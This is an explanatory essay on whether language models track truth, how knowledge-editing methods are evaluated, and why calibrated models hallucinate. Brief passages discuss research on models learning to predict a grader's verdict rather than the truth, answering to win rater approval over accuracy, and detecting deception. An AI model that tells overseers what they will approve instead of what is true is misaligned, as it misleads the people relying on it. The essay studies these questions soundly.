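# Whether language models have a notion of correctness, and how knowledge editing handles conflicting facts

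## How a language model learns facts, and what it means to edit one

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Most of a model's information about the world comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. That text contradicts itself, since it includes both outdated and current office-holders, and both common misconceptions and their corrections.

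Two lines of research start from this situation. One concerns whether a network trained on such text has any notion of correctness or only produces what is likely to come next. The other, knowledge editing (also called model editing), develops methods for changing a model's output about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. These methods have to handle new facts that conflict with one another or with what the model has already learned.

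### Pre-training and the cross-entropy loss

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the text begins "Mike Trout plays for the", and a good model gives a high probability to "Angels", the name of a baseball team. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to make that token more probable.

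The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. The loss is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what was actually there. A model that gives a low probability to something the text often contains pays heavily.

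Suppose that 70% of the documents that answer a certain question give answer A, that the other 30% give answer B, and that nothing else in the documents tells the two groups apart. If the model gives A the probability $q$ and B the probability $1-q$, its loss on the answer is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q).$$

The slope is zero where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 0.61. It rises to 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly, and to 1.39 if it puts 99% on A. The formula has no term for which answer is true. If B is true, the best output is still 70/30, and putting 99% on B would give a loss of 3.23, more than five times the minimum. For any mixture of answers, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text. This is because cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text, which the model cannot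 change, plus a penalty that is zero only when the two distributions match.

The example leaves out the clues that real documents carry about their origin, which a model can use because its probabilities depend on the preceding text. If A appears mostly in encyclopedias and B mostly in forum posts, the loss is lowest for a model that gives A the higher probability after encyclopedic prose and B the higher probability after forum prose. The calculation also assumes the best possible fit. A network of limited size may not reach that fit, and its deviations could favour true answers or false ones.

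A model that only matches frequencies can still be fairly accurate. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) considers a corpus in which half of the answers to a problem are correct and the errors take $N$ different forms. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and $0.5/N$ to each wrong one. With ten forms of error, the correct answer is ten times as probable as any other, even though the model has no preference for correct answers. This advantage disappears when the errors all take the same form, and Kalai and colleagues note that models may replicate the factual errors in their corpora.

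### How associations form during training

The loss does not explain how a model comes to hold a particular fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* using biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program wrote the biographies by filling sentence templates with these attributes, and the researchers trained a small model on them, with 44 million parameters by default. They then tested the model on biographies of the same people in wordings it had not seen used for those people, so memorising sentences was not enough. The researchers say a model has memorised something if it has stored only a string such as "Paris is the capital of France", and has knowledge if it can use the information in other wordings.

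Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned the overall statistics of the attributes, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then stayed flat at the level of an ideal model that knows those statistics but nothing about any individual. The model began to link people's names to their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was developing the attention patterns (the routes by which information moves from one token to another) required for recall. When the researchers gave a fresh model attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

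As soon as the model had learned facts about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. When the researchers later trained it on new individuals, its existing associations deteriorated quickly. Ordinary further training is thus a poor way to add a handful of facts, at least in this setting, which is a major reason to use more targeted methods. However, the invented biographies never contradict each other about a person, so the experiment cannot distinguish learning what is true from learning what is written in the texts.

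### Post-training

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one form of post-training. People rate a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher predicted ratings more likely. In another form, an automatic checker scores each answer, and the score serves as the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this works best for tasks such as mathematics and coding.

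Both forms can add a signal about correctness, which the pre-training loss lacks. A rater who knows that answer A is false can mark it down, however common it is in the corpus. But raters may also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness or concision, and a checker can enforce correctness only on tasks for which someone can write one.

### Facts as triples, and what it means to "know" one

Research on editing usually represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is located in" and the object is Seattle. To test whether a model holds the fact, the experimenter writes a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation, and looks at which object the model predicts.

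Researchers in this field usually say a model "knows" the fact if it completes such a sentence correctly. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this criterion in its formal definition. The criterion is weak because a model can meet it by getting just one wording right. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

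Fierro and colleagues compare this practice with definitions from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Under one of the stricter definitions, a model believes a proposition only if it gives the proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives, also believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that implies the opposite. Knowledge also requires the proposition to be true. Few people would fully meet this standard, since nobody draws every consequence of what they believe. But it requires coherence, the absence of contradictions within a set of beliefs or outputs, which is the property that matters for editing. Fierro and colleagues also find a mismatch in editing research. Researchers tend to use a single correct completion to decide which facts a model knows, but judge an edit by whether the new answer survives rewording.

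### What an edit does, and the three tests of success

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit as a change in the model's output for a prompt from an old object to a new one, usually made by changing the weights. Locate-then-edit methods, such as the early one by Meng and colleagues, pick out the layers that seem to store the fact and use a formula to change their weights. Other methods leave the weights alone and put the new fact into the prompt.

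Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests, though the names for them vary. The change of president in Mexico, an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), illustrates them.

| Test | Other names | Example question after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | reliability, efficacy | Who is the president of Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
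| Generality | paraphrase consistency | Who currently leads Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Locality | specificity, retention | What is the capital of France? | The model's answer before the edit |

As recently as November 2026, *ROSE* (2026) used the same three tests for models that process images as well as text. Its definition of locality counts the cases in which

$$f(x;\theta') = f(x;\theta),$$

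where $x$ is an unrelated question, $\theta$ stands for the weights before the edit and $\theta'$ for the weights after it. An unrelated answer that was wrong before the edit therefore passes if it is still wrong in the same way. Edit success compares the output with the answer that the experimenter requested, which may itself be false. In fact it usually is: Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations turn true outputs into false ones, and they cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. Like the pre-training loss, these tests measure agreement with a target, and the target need not be true.

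High scores can also be misleading. *KLOD* (2026) follows a common protocol in which, at each step, the evaluator gives the model the earlier tokens of the target answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. A model can therefore earn partial credit for a long name that it would never produce on its own.

Improving a model's score on one test can also lower its score on another. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, edit facts through the prompt, using a program that selects which examples to include. An earlier program of this type, rewarded for edit success alone, reached 87.1% on that test with a model of about three billion parameters, but preserved only 41.0% of neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues added penalties for failures of generality and locality.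 Edit success rose to 91.1% and the share of neighbouring facts preserved rose to 63.4%, but generality fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. They define generality to include questions whose answers depend logically on the edited fact, but their generality score covers only rewordings, which are easier.

### Aim, representation and behaviour

Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model has "no notion of truth or falsehood" (quoted in Levinstein and Herrmann). The phrase can mean several things, and each meaning requires different evidence.

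The question of whether a language model has a notion of correctness can be about the model's aim. In philosophy, a state's standard of correctness is what the state is supposed to achieve, and a state that falls short of it is defective. Hofweber and colleagues explain that the standard for belief is truth. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef without being one has made no mistake. The dispute is then over whether anything in a model's training gives its internal states this standard of truth.

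Asking whether a language model has a notion of correctness can mean asking whether something inside the network separates true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a network predict text. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activity in the network to count as a representation of truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Researchers look for such patterns with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to sort true statements from false ones using the network's internal activations.

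The question can also be only about behaviour, meaning whether the model's answers are accurate, however it produces them. An encyclopedia is reasonably accurate, although nobody thinks the book has the aim of being correct.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. In the 70/30 example, a network might contain an internal state that marks B as true and still output 70/30, because the loss rewards that output. A model that merely matches frequencies may answer correctly most of the time when errors are scattered. It may even build a world model, which represents how things are rather than what texts say. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such a world model would still serve to predict text, so an inaccurate but simpler one could work just as well. Success with a truth probe therefore does not show that a model aims at truth, and a high score on factual questions does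 not show that it either aims at truth or represents it internally.

### Conflicts between facts

Facts conflict when they cannot all be true as stated. Two edits may conflict with each other, as when one moves the Space Needle to Paris and a later one moves it to London. An edit may also conflict with what the model has already learned. Nearly every edit trivially conflicts with the old answer it is meant to replace, but the harder cases involve other facts. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Inter Miami to a club in another country, the model may still give Miami as his home.

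Finally, statements may conflict because they come from different times or sources. "The president of Mexico is Andrés Manuel López Obrador" was true until October 2024, and adding dates removes the contradiction with a statement that names his successor. Disagreements between sources are harder to resolve. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives models invented records in which, for example, a civil registry and a social media source disagree about the same person. Attributing each claim to its source makes both reports accurate but doesn't settle which claim is right. An editing method that stores bare triples cannot record the date or the source.

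### Why an edit needs a single world to spread through

Whether a model has a notion of correctness matters to editing because editors want related facts to change along with the edited one. Hase and colleagues report that earlier work aimed to add new knowledge while keeping the model's knowledge logically consistent. After the edit about Messi, the league he plays in and the country he lives in should change too. This expectation makes sense for a model that keeps its facts consistent, but training encourages consistency only to the extent that the model represents one world, in which a person has one employer and one home. A model that represents many texts can treat the old and new statements as things that different authors write.

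Hase and colleagues describe several ways the expectation could fail. A language model may simulate the many authors in its training data, so that each belief it expresses belongs only to the author it is simulating at the time. A bare edit does not specify an author, so it is unclear whose beliefs it changes, and the new fact may disappear when a different context leads the model to simulate someone else. Such a model could still be fairly consistent within one document, since most authors do not contradict themselves there, without being consistent across documents. On another view, the model resembles a database, which has no aim of being consistent, and the people who fill it are responsible for its contradictions.

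Even a model with one coherent set of beliefs might not revise them properly. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and post-training uses a fixed set of ratings, so neither requires the model to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. A few more training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" may do no more than raise the probability of the desired title.

However, Hase and colleagues point out that post-training rewards truthful and non-contradictory answers to some extent, and that models sometimes learn more from reliable data than from noisy data during later training. Nobody knows how strong these effects are. So when an edit fails to spread, the cause may be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the fact that the model was only reproducing its training texts.

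## Philosophical arguments on whether a model can aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state inside a network must do more than carry information to count as a belief. They consider it too quick to infer that models have beliefs from the premises that models know many facts and that knowing something involves believing it. People can also learn facts from things that know nothing. A reader can learn what a word means from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything.

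### The argument from the standard of correctness

Some critics doubt that anything inside a language model represents the world. Hofweber and colleagues grant that some internal states do. They argue that even these states are not beliefs if the model has had only pre-training:

1. Truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective even if it brings some benefit, such as confidence.
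2. Pre-training rewards only the prediction of text, so a state inside the network is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
3. A false state that helps prediction is not defective, so truth is not the standard for the network's states.
4. No state of such a network is a belief.

The conclusion also applies to a network that has built a world model. A network might predict stories about sunrise and sunset using an internal model in which the sun circles the earth. If this model were simpler than the correct one and predicted the stories equally well, it would do everything that pre-training requires.

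Hofweber and colleagues allow for exceptions. Post-training can reward truthful answers, which gives the states that help produce those answers a purpose beyond matching text. Perception could have the same effect if camera images changed the network's states the way sight changes a person's. Developers could also pre-train a model on text they had selected for being true. The selection has to be deliberate, because a corpus that merely happens to be true does not give the network's states the purpose of being true.

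Under this last condition, whether a model has beliefs could depend on why its developer chose the training data. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same true statements, one because the statements are true and the other because they are cheap to obtain. The networks would have the same weights and give the same answers, but perhaps only the first would have beliefs. If so, no experiment on a finished model can settle by itself whether the model has beliefs.

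### Raters reward what they believe

Hofweber and colleagues also raise the difficulty that raters in post-training can reward an answer only for being what they believe is true, not for being true. Shanahan (2022) makes a similar point in *Talking About Large Language Models*, where he describes a model after such training as still a model of how text continues, but one that now favours words raters would approve of.

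Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer grades its judgements. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere. A system that reports whether the code is correct then earns the same reward in training as one that predicts the engineer's verdict, and the two differ only on code with subtle bugs. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not otherwise favour either system may produce the one that predicts the verdict. If the engineer makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that a system can learn, then every system that performs optimally under all conditions will predict the verdict.

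The result for error-free grading shows that this can happen, but not how often. Something else about the training, such as what the network has already learned from text, might favour the system that reports the truth. People face a version of the same problem, since a child learns partly from the approval of adults who are sometimes wrong. Hofweber and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute whether perception connects anyone to the truth or only to how things appear. Their paper leaves open exactly what a state needs in order to have truth as its standard.

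### Why coherence depends on the aim

The same reasoning applies to contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from a world that contains none. A detective may have conflicting evidence about whether a suspect was at the scene, but the suspect either was or was not there, and the detective is trying to find out which. Contradictory beliefs are a fault in someone trying to find the truth. A language model learns from text, which contains many contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be performing well. It needs to be coherent only if it also aims at truth.

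To extend the argument to uncertain beliefs, they need a measure of credence, the strength with which someone believes a proposition. A model's own probabilities cannot serve directly, since they concern the next token and not whether a proposition is true. Hofweber and colleagues therefore look at how the model would continue after the question "Is it the case that $p$?" They write $as(p)$ for the total probability of all continuations that agree ("yes", "indeed" and so on) and $ds(p)$ for the total probability of all those that disagree. The model's credence in $p$ is then

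$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

For example, suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives a probability of 0.40 to "yes", 0.05 to other ways of agreeing and 0.15 to all ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.40 goes to continuations that do neither, such as a refusal to answer. So $as(p) = 0.45$ and $ds(p) = 0.15$, and the credence is $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Dividing by 0.60, the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing, keeps the model's tendency to refuse from counting as doubt about the claim.

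The formula does not force credences to be coherent. If the experimenter separately asks whether Canberra is *not* the capital, the same model might have a credence of 0.50. The two credences then add up to 1.25, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues explain why this is a fault using the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. The table compares the model's credences with a coherent pair.

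| Credence in $p$ | Credence in not-$p$ | Brier score if $p$ is true | Brier score if $p$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative is closer to the truth whichever way the facts turn out. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent before knowing which statements are true. This reason does not apply to a model that only matches contradictory text, and its credences in a statement and in its negation could both properly exceed one half.

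The measure relies only on a model's answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies. It also assumes that one number captures something stable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a similar assumption by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. It found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that such predictions are generally better for more capable models. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to models helps to predict their behaviour. It does not establish that the process producing the behaviour aims at truth, because a stable estimate of what most texts say could also make a model predictable.

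Contradictory answers are hard to interpret. A model post-trained for truthfulness should be coherent, but its pre-training still pushes it to reproduce the contradictions in its training text. When it contradicts itself, it may have failed to keep its beliefs coherent, or it may have correctly predicted text that contains contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these explanations by training models on text with a controlled amount of contradiction.

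The argument has also been applied to knowledge editing. An edit changes a model from outside rather than in response to evidence, so it is not a rational revision of the model's beliefs. But the requirement of coherence applies to a model's state, however it got there. An edit that leaves contradictions therefore makes a model worse by its own standard if the model aims at truth, whereas if it only predicts text, the contradictions are a fault only from the editor's point of view.

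### Truth as a means to prediction

Shanahan argued that a network which only models the order of words cannot have internal mechanisms that are sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the output with the process that produces it. In decision theory, an ideal agent cares only about how good the outcomes are, but it needs beliefs to choose its actions. They give the example of an investor who cares only about profit but tracks truth because doing so helps her make money. A network could likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict the next token.

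Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Theorists have described strategic situations in which evolution would favour creatures that misperceive what they stand to gain, and others in which learning about the environment is not worth the effort. Predicting text might resemble these cases, or it might resemble investing, where accuracy usually helps.

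This reply does not directly refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a network might build a true world model because such a model is useful. But it casts doubt on their inference from what pre-training rewards to what each internal state is for. The investor forms her beliefs to make money, but a false belief about a company is still a mistake even if she profits from it. Human belief may also have evolved because it helped people survive. If the purpose of a whole process always set the standard for its parts, the standard for human belief would then be survival rather than truth.

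One possible solution is that a state has truth as its standard if it performs its function *by* being true. Human beliefs would then qualify, but so might some states of a model that has only been pre-trained, if training preserved those states because they tracked the truth. Hofweber and colleagues would then need another difference between people and models, and the most promising candidate is that people can check their beliefs against the world.

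Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. He considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and uses the editing method of Meng and colleagues to keep its predictions accurate. He finds it more compelling to speak of belief for that whole system, though its network is still a sequence predictor and the system remains very unlike a person.

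In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to say that all systems built on language models lack beliefs. He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it applies most naturally to something that can find things out, for example by looking to see whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word becomes more appropriate as a system gains the ability to process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot, and many current assistants can already do several of these. His remark that a model has no notion of truth or falsehood therefore applies to the network by itself, but much less clearly to an assistant that can look up an answer and revise its view.

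### One network, many speakers

Another objection is that a network does not have a single point of view. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Each of its 10,000 documents consisted of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small language model on the documents without labeling their authors.

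The model learned to distinguish the types of author. Of the documents it generated, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted an author of the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the model's internal state halfway through a document with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. He concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to believe any particular proposition, and that only the authors it simulates have beliefs.

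The experiment shows that a network can learn who believes what without learning which beliefs are true. But nothing in the encyclopedia depended on which statements were true, so tracking truth could not have helped the model. In real text, by contrast, facts about the world influence what most people write.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that there is no "true" speaker with beliefs of its own behind the characters a chatbot plays. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it does not normally settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits. They think of the chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of possibilities that narrows during the conversation.

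On this view, a model's factual error may not reflect a false belief. Suppose a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A person who gave this answer would probably hold a false belief, but Shanahan and colleagues say the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, and the answer is right for that role.

Their paper mainly concerns models before post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to current assistants. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant could then aim at truth, much as a character in a novel can be honest. Hofweber and colleagues instead attribute the aim to states of the network itself.

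Some evidence suggests that a model has an internal representation shared by the characters it plays. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it asserted but barely changed the output of truth probes, whereas some kinds of further training changed both.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

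All these arguments assume that a model's outputs can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They point out that whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They argue that all words need such intentions to have a meaning, since any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. In their view, models lack these intentions because they only process numbers that stand for tokens, and the same kind of network could process proteins or brain scans.

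Other philosophers reply that words already have meanings in the community that uses them. A student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic says something false about Peano when she repeats it, even if she knows nothing else about him. A model might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the student refers to Peano only because she intends to use his name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so she is not talking about the emperor when she uses it.

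Their case that models cannot have even simple, unspoken intentions is less convincing. One of their reasons is that "bat" gets the same numerical code in both senses, but this is true only at the start of processing. As Levinstein and Herrmann explain, each layer of the network then changes a token's representation using information from the tokens before it, so "bat" can have a different representation after "cricket" than after "cave". This removes one reason for thinking that the network cannot distinguish the two meanings, though the difference does not amount to an intention.

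If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model cannot be truthful in the strict sense, because it never asserts anything. They still accept that people gain knowledge from its outputs. Readers interpret the words as if a competent speaker had produced them, and often form true beliefs as a result. Their conclusion therefore does not affect how reliable a model is in practice.

### Reliability, honesty and correcting errors

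A dictionary is reliable without a notion of correctness of its own, because its editors cared about getting the definitions right. A model's accuracy may likewise come from people. When a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, it probably combines what many people have written rather than weighing the evidence. It likely gives more weight to relevant texts that resemble the sources of answers rewarded in post-training. A model can state that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having checked the proof, as most people do. This account is partly speculative, since researchers do not fully understand how models produce their answers.

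Combining sources in this way can make a model more accurate than the people it learned from. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority answer is right about 78% of the time. This gain, like the one from scattered errors in a corpus, disappears if the sources all make the same mistakes. It can also help if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer is then more likely to depend on that reasoning, although models do not always follow the steps they have written. In all these cases, the model needs a notion of correctness only in the weakest sense, that its behaviour tracks the truth.

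Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that is true and an honest answer as one that reports what the speaker considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. They prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. The two can differ for less capable or less well-informed systems, so a high accuracy score does not show that a model is honest.

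An honest model must have its own view of the facts, separate from what it says. This requires a notion of correctness in the sense of an internal representation of what is true, which can be hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often contradict themselves, and that if a model only talks and never acts, there may be no clear evidence of which statement is its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for beliefs by checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, and finds that larger models pass more often. Consistency is some evidence of a settled view, but a model that simulates one consistent speaker would also pass.

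Whether honesty also requires aiming at truth depends on what a belief is. Friedl and colleagues use a definition that requires only a subjective model of the world that assigns probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard. On that view, a model whose states all lacked this standard would have no beliefs to be honest about.

Noticing and correcting one's own errors comes closest to requiring an aim. To correct an answer, a system must treat it as failing some standard, but that standard need not be truth. A spelling checker corrects words by comparing them with a list, and it will enforce any mistake in that list. Likewise, a model that has learned to satisfy raters can revise answers they would reject without distinguishing what is true from what they would approve.

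Aiming at truth differs from aiming at approval when, for example, a rater shares a common misconception and objects to a correct answer. A model that aims at approval then has a reason to withdraw the answer, whereas a model that aims at truth has a reason to keep it and to regard the rater as mistaken.

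## What prediction and grading reward: learning theory and experiments that change the reward

Whether a model comes to aim at truth or at approval depends partly on what its training rewards. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examine what next-word prediction and the usual tests reward. The article, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and grew out of their 2025 preprint, concerns hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

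### Why error-free text still leads to errors

False statements in the training text can cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors can arise even without them. A model that fits error-free text well will still generate errors if valid texts are hard to tell from invalid ones.

The analysis divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training distribution $p$ gives probability only to valid texts. The model generates texts from its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that a generated text belongs to $E$.

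Next they set up a classification task, "Is it valid?" Half of the examples come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. The rule is to accept a text $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong, then

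$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts the rule accepts. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof looks separately at the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification examples. The model generates an accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
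- **It rejects a valid text.** Suppose the rejected texts have a total probability of $m$ in the training distribution. They then account for $m/2$ of the classification examples. The model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least $m - \delta$. Valid texts can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

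Adding the two cases gives the bound. A version of the theorem for questions works the same way, with separate sets of valid and wrong answers for each question.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the training text never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose also that the answer is always the right date in the distribution the model is learning. A model that has learned only what dates look like gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the examples. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 2/364$, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

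A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would assign probability 1 to a reply that never appears in the distribution, so $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem therefore restricts only models with a small $\delta$.

Kalai and colleagues regard a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration, the property that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They also explain why pre-training should produce it. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all texts in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This argument requires a network flexible enough to make that change, and it applies only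 to pre-training. They expect a model that no longer hallucinates after post-training to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a misspelled word it has never seen. A birthday follows no pattern that would let a model work it out. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor on errors from the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. This is the share of training examples that give the only answer in the training data to a particular question, leaving out replies such as "I don't know". With $N$ training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

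$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$.

Facts seen once matter, even though a model could memorise them, because their number indicates how many facts the model has not seen at all. The proof in the article's supplement makes this inference with the Good–Turing estimate. If a naturalist records 1,000 animals and 200 of them are the only member of their species in the record, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, roughly 20% of further questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays are missing. A calibrated model answers these questions about as often as they are answered in the training distribution, and its answers are almost always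 wrong.

The correction terms are small only when there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound cannot be much higher in general.

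The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. But singletons do not explain every error. For example, models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear in many reference lists.

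A model may also be badly suited to a pattern that exists. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, that prediction must be wrong at least half the time.

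### What the theorem assumes about truth

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and post-training can teach it to do so even where the training text would give an answer. The theorem also does not give an error rate for any finished assistant.

It also does not show that a network contains a detector of truth. The classifier is a rule that the mathematician applies to the model's output probabilities. Still, the inequality has a consequence that bears on the question of correctness. Rearranged, it becomes

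$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(\mathrm{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right).$$

If a model generates errors 2% of the time, $\delta$ is 1%, and valid texts are very rare compared with possible errors, the rule misclassifies at most about 1.5% of the examples. A calibrated model that seldom errs therefore has probabilities that separate valid texts from errors, which is correctness in the behavioural sense. The test is an easy one because the errors are random, so most of them will be obscure falsehoods that nobody has written rather than popular misconceptions.

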